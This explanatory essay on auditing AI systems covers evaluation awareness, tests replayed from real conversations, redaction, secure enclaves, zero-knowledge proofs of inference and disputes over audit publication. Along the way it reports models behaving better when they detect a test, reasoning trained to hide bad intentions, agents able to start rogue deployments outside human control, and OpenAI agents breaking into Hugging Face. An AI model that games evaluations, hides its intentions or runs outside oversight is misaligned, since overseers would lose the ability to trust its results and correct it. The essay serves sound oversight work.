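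The score can therefore change a lot without any change in how the model behaves in real use. Suppose guessing an objective correctly has the same effect as being told it. If the model guesses correctly in 60 percent of runs and mistakes the test for prompt injection in the rest, it succeeds about 62 percent of the time. Clearer wording that raises correct guesses to 80 percent would raise the success rate to about 77 percent.

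Hobbhahn's and OpenAI's findings are compatible, because a model trying to pass may do better if it guesses the objective correctly and worse if it doesn't. But this means an auditor can't apply a standard correction, such as assuming that every model is 10 percent less safe than it appears in tests. The auditor should look for signs of how the model interpreted the test's purpose, repeat the task with different descriptions, and report the range of results. Hiding every sign of a test may not work for long. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI said in December that each new generation of its models shows more evaluation awareness.

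### Tests built from real use

Tests made from real conversations avoid some of these problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes recent user conversations, removes identifying details, keeps the opening part of each one and has the new model continue from there. The company can then estimate how often the model will misbehave after release. It aims to cover a wider range of situations in realistic proportions and to give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI has used the results to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform release decisions.

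The method has limits for an auditor. The old conversations can't include things users will start trying only when the new model makes them possible. If the model is an agent, it may take an action its predecessor didn't, and someone then has to simulate what happens next.

After an unreleased OpenAI model designed to work for long periods misbehaved, the company paused its internal use and turned the observed failures into adversarial tests. OpenAI reported that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is good evidence that the tests measured something relevant, though it comes from the company that designed both the tests and the fix.

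Privacy is the main obstacle to using real data. Laboratories usually can't share users' conversations, so the most informative evidence often stays with the company being audited, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute that outsiders could use. Public conversations are easier to check, but they may come from people whose needs differ from those of the company's users, and a model's training data may include them.

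Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, because the rest of a conversation may still identify someone. It can also spoil the test. If every customer's name becomes "[NAME]", the customer-service agent has no personal data to reveal, and it may detect the test from the placeholder. Consistent fictional names and addresses would work better.

Publishing mistakes are also hard to undo. CatchBench's builders originally published the descriptions that came with their configurations, some of which contained the authors' contact details. They have since removed the descriptions from all 1,187 records, but anyone can still find the descriptions in the project's public history.

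If the conversations have to stay inside the company, the auditor should at least choose which ones to replay, taking the same precautions as when it samples a log.

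## Checking evidence the auditor may not see in full

Conversations that must stay inside a company can still serve as evidence. The company can hand over an edited copy, let the auditor read the originals under supervision, or run a computation on the originals and prove that it ran correctly. Each method requires the auditor to trust something different.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it proves | What the auditor still trusts |
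| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field-level redaction | A signed log entry | The entry with some fields hidden | The visible fields are the ones someone signed | The truth of the original entry |
| Erasing contents | A log with encrypted contents | The log without them | The remaining entries are unchanged | The company's account of what it erased |
| Removing identifiers | Users' conversations | Edited conversations | Nothing by itself | That the company removed only identifiers |
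| Supervised access | The originals | The auditor's notes | What the auditor saw | That the company showed the real and complete originals |
| Secure enclave | The company's model and the auditor's test | A signed score | This test gave this score on this model | The hardware and its maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model and an input | An output and a proof | The output came from that model and input | The proof software, and that customers get the same model |

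### Hiding fields in a signed record

Suppose the firm with the email agent may not show its auditor the names of its staff. One entry in the authorization server's log has four fields (the shortened hashes and random values are invented):

| Field | Value | Random value | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 6 March, 10:02 | 83f1… | 4c9e… |
| Approver | Maria Lopez | c07a… | b215… |
| Action | Send attachment | 19d4… | e68b… |
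| Decision | Approved | 5ab2… | 07f3… |

When the server writes the entry, it generates a new random value for each field and hashes the field's name, its value and the random value together. Then it signs the list of four hashes. To hide the approver, the firm gives the auditor the other three fields with their random values, but only the hash b215… for the approver. The auditor recalculates the three hashes, puts b215… second in the list and checks the signature. If someone had changed the decision from "Refused" to "Approved", the check would fail.

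The firm can later reveal the name and its random value, and the auditor can check that they produce b215… when hashed together. The firm can't substitute another employee, because it would need a second name and random value with the same hash. SD-JWT, an IETF standard from 2025, uses this construction for signed data such as digital identity documents.

Without the random value, anyone could work out the hidden name by guessing. The hash of "Maria Lopez" would always be the same, so a reader with a list of 5,000 employees could hash every name and look for b215…, which takes a laptop less than a second. Phone numbers could be guessed too, because one graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes per second, enough to try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in seconds. A 128-bit random value gives each name about 3 × 10^38 possible hashes, which is too many to try.

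New random values also hide patterns that the auditor may need. If one person approved 200 emails in an hour, they probably weren't reading them, but the 200 hashes would all be different. The firm can solve this by adding a field with a pseudonym such as "approver 17".

A dishonest firm could hide the decision field only in entries where the server refused permission. The firm and the auditor should therefore agree in advance which fields the firm may hide, and the firm should hide them in every entry. The signed list also has to go into the tamper-evident log when the server writes the entry. Otherwise the firm could sign a new list with different values for the audit.

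### Erasing contents without breaking the log

Deleting a person's data from a log would normally break its hash chain. A company can avoid this by encrypting each entry's contents and, when it has to delete them, destroying the encryption key. The encrypted data stays in place, so the hashes still match, but nobody can read the contents in the log or in any backup copies.

aiAuthZ, the gateway that decides what an AI agent may do, also keeps its chain valid after deletion. Kodathala calls the method crypto-erasure, though it clears the encrypted contents and doesn't depend on destroying a key. The entry itself remains, with a mark that shows the erasure, and the gateway adds another entry to record it. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover the decision and a hash of the contents, and both survive.

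One master key protects all the sensitive data in aiAuthZ, so destroying it would erase everyone's data. If the company clears only the main database, whoever holds the master key can still read old backups. A separate key for each person would solve both problems.

The surviving hash may also reveal a short message, such as a name or "yes", because aiAuthZ computes a plain SHA-256 hash of each message and a reader could hash likely guesses and compare the results. Adding a random value before hashing and erasing it with the contents would prevent this, but then nobody could use the hash to authenticate a copy of the message found elsewhere.

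After an erasure, the auditor can still count how often the gateway refused permission but can't judge whether the refusals were right. An auditor who needs the contents should take a sample before the scheduled deletion. The dates of erasures are also worth checking, especially if many happened after the audit was announced.

### Removing names from conversations

In a log, a name has its own field, but users can identify themselves anywhere in a conversation. Companies use software to find and replace names, addresses and account numbers in the text. Suppose the software finds 99 percent of these details and every conversation contains five. It will miss at least one in about 5 percent of conversations (1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049), or nearly 500 in a set of 10,000.

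Very few facts can be enough to identify someone without their name. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code were enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63 percent. Conversations often contain more than three such facts. For example, a user in a town of 50,000 people might mention being a 34-year-old woman, a nurse and the mother of twins. About 300 women there might be 34, perhaps eight of them nurses, and probably only one of those eight has twins.

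AI models make this kind of search much easier. In January 2026, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University reported using models with web search on 24 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published without names. The models linked six of the interviews to specific scientific works, and so to the works' authors.

A company could likewise try to identify users in a random sample of conversations before it gives the full set to an auditor. If nobody can identify the user in any of 300 conversations, the calculation for a clean sample gives an upper limit of about 1 percent on the share that are identifiable. In a set of 100,000 conversations, that could still mean nearly 1,000 identifiable ones, and a better model might identify more.

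The auditor also needs to know that the company removed nothing else. A passage in which the agent gave dangerous advice could disappear along with a name. The company should hash the originals before editing them, so that the auditor can visit its offices and compare a few randomly chosen originals with the edited copies.

### Supervised access

Financial auditors, prospective buyers of a company and hired hackers routinely see confidential material under controlled terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as letting part of the audit team read certain documents on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. The rest of the team has to rely on the readers' notes, so at least two people should read anything important, and the auditor should choose them.

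When even a small team is not allowed to search a database freely, an employee can run the auditor's queries while the auditor watches. The auditor keeps the query and a total, such as the number of emails sent without approval in March. The auditor can confirm what appeared on the screen, but the employee may have been searching an incomplete copy of the database.

The auditor can test for this with a query whose answer they already know. In the email example, they could ask how many emails the agent sent in March and compare the answer with the mail gateway's count. They could also have a colleague send the agent a request a week before the audit and then look for it in the database. Choosing some of the queries on the day keeps anyone from preparing the answers.

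Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. If the company supplies the model and its instructions, the summary deserves no more trust than one written by an employee. An auditor who can supply the instructions and compare a few random passages with the originals has better evidence.

Supervised access is the least technical of these methods, but it lets an auditor follow up on surprises. Someone reading incident reports may notice a kind of failure that nobody thought to ask about, while an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can cover only the checks someone programmed.

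### Running a test in a secure enclave

A company may refuse to give an auditor its model weights, and the auditor doesn't want the company to see the test questions in advance. A *secure enclave* can keep both the weights and the questions secret. It is a protected part of a processor that runs code its operator cannot read or change, and it can prove which code it ran.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and used it to test Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A test has six steps:

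1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware hashes the software it loaded and signs that hash together with the enclave's public key. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. The company and the auditor each compare the hash with that of the published software and check the hardware maker's signature.
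4. The company encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The enclave decrypts and hashes both, then runs the test in an isolated area, where malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the rest of the enclave.
6. The enclave releases a single overall score, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The attestation goes into a public log.

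A customer can later use the model in another enclave, which loads the weights only if their hash matches. This check is stronger evidence than a spreadsheet of hashes from the company. It doesn't cover the system prompt or filters unless the enclave hashed them too.

The prototype was slow and expensive compared with a GPU, the type of chip that usually runs AI models:

| | Enclave | Similar processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
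| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Processing 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave also cost about 48 times as much, mostly because it ran on an ordinary processor. Using an enclave only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that an enclave on a suitable GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

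The enclave's score was lower partly because the researchers had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave's memory. Their system can compress a model inside an enclave and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that the compressed version came from the original but not that the two behave alike.

In August 2026, Google let outsiders use GPU enclaves to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model it had released about a year earlier. AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, used unreleased questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software that coordinated the tests. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could see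 neither the questions nor the answers.

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried OpenMined's software with public material only, including the old model GPT-2. The Gemini test was the first in which both sides had secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google had previously protected outside testers' questions through contracts and by not logging them.

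The Gemini test is good evidence that an enclave can keep questions secret in practice. But the test ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers were relying on the enclave to keep Google out of its own machines. Neither announcement gives the running costs.

AI companies have other reasons to adopt this technology. Anthropic is developing servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read users' encrypted data, partly to protect its model weights from theft. If such servers came into everyday use, an auditor could compare their attestations with the one from the safety test.

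### When an enclave's guarantee fails

Researchers have broken the guarantees of several kinds of enclave. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. Others interfere with the enclave from the surrounding machine or exploit the way the processor handles memory. Some require physical access, which a company that owns the data centre can easily get.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that an attestation moves trust to the hardware maker's keys, the built-in software and the hardware's resistance to such attacks. The method also requires particular GPUs and doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. An auditor may therefore have to test a model on different hardware from that used to serve customers.

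An auditor should accept an attestation only if it identifies the hardware and the version of its built-in software, and if neither had a known, unrepaired flaw at the time of the test. If researchers later publish an attack that can forge attestations, the auditor needs other evidence for the score. If the attack only leaks data, the old score may still be sound, but the questions may no longer be secret enough to use again.

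Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. A forger would then have to break every maker's enclave to make the results agree. But a leak from any one enclave could expose the model or the questions, so an auditor has to decide whether a false score or a leak would do more harm.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and it needs no special hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work toward letting a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The commitment works like a hash of the weights, so the company can't later substitute another model.

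The proof relies on the fact that checking a large calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, known as matrices. Suppose a company multiplies a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It reports the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50. A checker picks two random numbers, 2 and 3, and does three short calculations:

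- The second table times the random pair: (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)
- The first table times that result: (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)
- The reported table times the random pair: (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 51×3) = (104, 239)

The last two lines should match but don't, so the checker has found the error without multiplying the two tables. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 1,700 times fewer multiplications than repeating the work.

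In a real proof, the company commits to all the numbers before it learns the random ones, so it can't adjust its answers to pass. It usually derives the random numbers from a hash of its commitments. The company also does the checking calculations itself, in a form that outsiders can verify without seeing the weights.

These proofs have improved quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters (learned numbers), as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, handles a model with about 400 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

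| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters (16 billion used per token) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for a sample of one response's computation | Designed to, but the proof of this is incomplete |

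The overhead is still large. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

That would be far too slow to use on every customer's request, but a safety test is much smaller. If each of the 1,000 conversations in the customer-service test were 4,096 tokens long, Sable could prove them all in about 26 hours on one GPU, for about $64. The auditor would receive more than 130 gigabytes of proofs and need about five hours on one processor core to check them. However, Solberg warns that a system of this kind would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Such a system therefore suits models with public weights.

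FlashProve and Sable also do not prove the arithmetic of the model that companies normally serve. Both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding differences between runs. The most likely next token in FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 percent in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5, it differs at 13.7 percent of positions.

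Overall scores can change much less than individual tokens. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's version stayed within 1.6 points of the original on a general knowledge test. But an auditor shouldn't assume that a safety result carries over, because one different word near the start can turn a refusal into an answer. The company should either serve the whole-number version or test both.

The auditor also has to check which part of an answer a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token after a passage of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, though less strictly. Neither setting checks random sampling. A reply that has been cut short also passes, so a company could cut off an answer in a safety test just before it became harmful. Sable proves every generated token and the rule for when to stop.

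Song's system uses random samples to try to prove the computation that companies really run. But at the default settings, a company could still pass after skipping just under half of the computation or replacing just under half of the tokens. Lowering that limit from 50 to 10 percent makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Even a 10 percent limit would be too loose for a safety test if a few words made the answer dangerous.

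*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster check. The company takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation, and then reveals a path through the network. The proof includes the weights along that path, so it reveals part of the model, and it checks only part of the calculation.

Mathematical proofs of a system's design don't rule out software bugs. FlashProve gives a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that its protocol is sound and hides the weights, but it only tests the programs that carry out the protocol. An auditor should therefore record the version of the proof software, as they would for an enclave.

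With a zero-knowledge proof, the company sees the auditor's questions because it has to run the model on them, whereas an enclave hides them. The proof is therefore better suited to questions that are already public, or that the auditor reveals on the day and never reuses.

### Proofs about training data

A company could use similar methods to support a claim that it kept papers on dangerous viruses out of its training data. It would hash every document, sort the hashes and build a Merkle tree from them. To prove that a particular paper is absent, it would show the auditor the two neighbouring hashes that the paper's hash would fall between. The auditor would learn almost nothing else about the data. But the company would also have to prove that it sorted the list correctly. The proof would also miss a copy of the paper with one extra space, because that copy would have a completely different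 hash.

A broader proof could show that a filter examined and accepted every document in a dataset. It would also have to show that the company trained the model on that dataset alone, which is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested part of the work for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. For 512 tokens, proving the covered operations took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. Committing to the largest model's weights would add about half an hour.

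At 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens, covering a trillion tokens of training data would take about 8,000 years on one such machine. Companies could divide the work among many machines, but for now spot checks are more realistic. A few spot checks might show that the company used the committed data in the steps checked, but they could easily miss a short period of training on other data.

### Correct scores from poor tests

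Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation was correct, but not that the test was a good one. They would just as readily verify the results of a test made up of 1,000 easy questions, or one in which the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved unusually well.

An enclave could sign different scores for the same test results, depending on the scoring rule. The model in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave scored 51.4 percent on the general knowledge test, but 57.4 percent if they left out answers that the grading program couldn't interpret.

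Secrecy also makes a poor test harder to notice. If the auditor would otherwise be the only one to read the questions, a regulator or second auditor should review them. The auditor may also need to see more than the overall score, because they can't regrade answers by hand if the enclave releases only the score. The enclave could release a small random sample of answers without revealing much about the weights.

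The enclave should add an entry to the public log when each test begins, before anyone knows the score. This would expose a company that repeats a test and publishes only its best result.

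## Redaction of audit reports and control over publication

An auditor may see all the evidence and still be unable to publish it. Suppose a firm that uses an AI agent to send emails shows its auditor who approved each one, but the published report leaves out the names. The auditor could check whether one person had approved 200 emails in an hour, so hiding the names from readers doesn't weaken the conclusion. If the firm had also hidden the names from the auditor, the auditor would have had to narrow or qualify the conclusion.

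A redaction in the published report affects only what readers can check for themselves. They have to trust that the auditor read the hidden evidence, understood it and described it fairly. Investors trust accountants in the same way, because an audit opinion runs to a few pages and the evidence stays in the auditor's files. But regulators license accountants and inspect those files, and AI auditors do not yet have comparable supervision. Hashes can prove that the visible part of a record is genuine, but they can't show whether the hidden part would change the conclusion.

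A company decides what to cut from its own safety report, but control over the auditor's report depends on the contract between them. The contract may let the company comment on a draft, remove confidential details, approve the whole text or block publication. METR has worked under all of these arrangements and has been unusually open about them.

### What METR saw and readers did not

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, because METR had received sensitive information about the model. The published version left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato listed these cuts in an online comment and said none had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Sato also thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public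 report that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

"No effect on our conclusions" can mean that the company did not make the auditor change its conclusions, or that the conclusions would hold up without the hidden evidence. Sato's comment shows that OpenAI did not make METR change its conclusions, but a reader still can't tell whether the published evidence alone is enough to support them.

METR dealt with that question two months later, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had written a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR the text with and without redactions, and asked for public comment on both the argument and the cuts. METR considered four things:

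- how much Anthropic had cut, and what kind of information it was
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of the hidden information was material to METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had cut technical details about how it filtered training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed and how far its internal research had progressed. It said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed with both reasons and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which assured readers that there were no hidden gaps elsewhere.

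Only two of the redacted items mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" (computing power combined with improvements in algorithms) used to train Opus 4. The other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended a summary, and Anthropic added one. However, METR could not directly verify the compute estimate, so it had to trust Anthropic's number, and readers had to trust METR's account of it.

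METR published the questions in its assurance checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. In one answer, Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is a strong argument for showing auditors what the public can't see, since no outside reader could have asked the follow-up question. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published.

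Anthropic read METR's review before publication under their confidentiality agreement and made no changes. METR understood informally that the purpose of this reading was to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions.

### Five marked cuts and an unused veto

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, each explained in a footnote. Four footnotes gave the reason as "intellectual property protection" and the fifth gave it as public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found these labels broadly fair, with two corrections. One of the four passages labeled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It judged that publishing all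 five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, and said that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its own conclusions.

Besides the five marked passages, readers did not see Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions, and METR did not assess whether those answers should have been in the report. Some of the answers changed METR's assessment. METR had raised a significant objection about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, but downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic supplied more results from an automated scan of the tasks. METR also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks and that Anthropic had done a basic human check of those.

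METR labelled such changes, so readers could see where private information had made it less critical. Without the labels, they would have seen a milder review and assumed that the published evidence justified it. Readers can make the same mistake when a report relies on a separate confidential document, because the text has no black bars to show that something was withheld. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, drew on a non-public supplement with results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster research.

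Anthropic had more control over the March review than over the October one. It could redact sensitive information, though METR could disclose any redactions, and it could also veto publication. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted detail. In future reviews, METR wants companies to have a right to redact but no general veto.

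A veto can distort the public record even if a company seldom uses it, because outsiders don't know which reviews are missing. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if the review had never appeared.

METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report, because Anthropic revised the report after reading the first draft of METR's review. The later review had two fewer significant objections and six fewer minor ones. METR recommends that readers use the earlier review, which covers the report as METR first received it. This is a good rule for auditors generally. A company deserves credit for correcting its mistakes, but readers should also learn what the company was ready to rely on before anyone checked it.

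### A company that leaves without anyone knowing

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to confidential information. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

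METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report. They had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made small edits to improve accuracy or add information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements that required METR to submit reports for approval.

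The companies had other ways to limit what the public learned, however. Any company could have left the project for any reason and without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, which METR called a "silent exit". Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four named took part and left.

Letting companies withdraw silently from a study before publication could make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose an auditor studies ten companies and finds serious problems at four. If three of those four withdraw, the published report covers seven companies and describes serious problems at one. Every statement in the report could be true, but readers would think that about 14 percent of the companies had serious problems when the auditor had found them at 40 percent. Publishing the list of participants at the start would prevent this, though some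 companies might then refuse to join.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that no other redacted information had been important to those conclusions, but acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement and that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims.

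METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither easy to defend nor particularly relevant to its central assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards.

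Leaving out a poorly supported criticism is reasonable, and an auditor would do the same with poorly supported praise. The high bar for contesting cuts is harder to defend. A reader commented under the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. METR does not take payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept model access and free usage. A company that disliked a report could make the next one harder to produce.

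### Hiding the most informative evidence

An auditor may also change a report without removing any facts. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Their investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). The investigators said the report omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from exclusions they had identified. They also acknowledged changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

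Some of those changes may well have been improvements. But a rule about marking redactions doesn't cover changes of emphasis, because they leave no blacked-out text. Publishing the company's comments alongside the report, with any secrets removed, would let readers judge whether the auditor had given in to the company.

The most consequential cuts were those Anthropic made to METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast the company's research was accelerating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

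In the earlier cases, METR had said that little or nothing important to its conclusions was missing without some notice. This time the missing evidence was central. METR had seen it and could still base its estimate on it, but the redactions left outside researchers much less able to find a mistake. This was especially serious because a second team might have interpreted much of the evidence differently.

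Anthropic allowed some criticism to be published. METR reported that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, but the redactions made it harder for readers to judge by how much.

### The dispute over embedded auditors

Auditors are starting to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. This makes publication rights more important, because an embedded auditor learns far more than one who tests a finished model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that embedded auditors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

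Both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) attributes their caution to a fear that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. The companies were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

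The two people said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October (Stan, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, 2026). One of the two people added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided on their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

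Anthropic's reason for supervising newcomers would justify reading a draft and correcting errors, but it does not explain why the company needs to approve the report. A new firm that misunderstands a model can publish the company's correction next to its own finding. New firms also have less reputation and bargaining power than METR, so they most need protection from the company's edits.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had already set out conditions for embedding evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

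Publication rights are of little use if employees are afraid to talk to the auditor. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It isn't clear from the public record which account is right, but an auditor at OpenAI would have good reason to ask staff in private whether they feel free to answer questions.

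### Reasons for secrecy and the case against it

Some information would be dangerous to publish. A report on how agents evade a company's monitoring could serve as instructions for another agent or a human attacker. Anthropic cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for secrecy, and gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive subjects. Secrecy can also help the audit, because a company that expected every document to be published would show the auditor fewer of them, and its staff would write less candidly in the ones it did show.

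The fear of leaks also has some basis. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

An auditor can reduce this risk without giving up control of its report. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such precautions protect against leaks by employees and break-ins, but they do not stop the auditor from deliberately publishing a secret. A narrow right to remove specified confidential details is enough to prevent that.

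Critics mainly object that the same fact can be both a trade secret and important safety evidence. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, a rival could use the estimate of effective compute for Opus 4 to work out how Anthropic trains its models, but the estimate also helps show whether the new model might be much more capable than its tested predecessors.

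The argument that publication could accelerate rivals is harder to assess, because withholding information for this reason serves both safety and the company's business. The argument also gets stronger as the evidence becomes more alarming. If a company found a way for AI to speed up its research tenfold, the public would urgently need to know, but publishing the details could help competitors do the same. The company can often publish the size of the effect without the method, as METR's estimate of a doubling shows. This doesn't work when readers need the method to judge whether the number is right.

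The company has an interest in what gets redacted, which is another reason it should not decide alone. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them, and Reuters notes that both may be planning very large stock market listings. Investors might care a great deal about a paragraph that the company considers a trade secret.

### What the law requires

California has the clearest rule on explaining redactions to the public. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety documents. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the concerns behind it allow, and keep the unredacted information.

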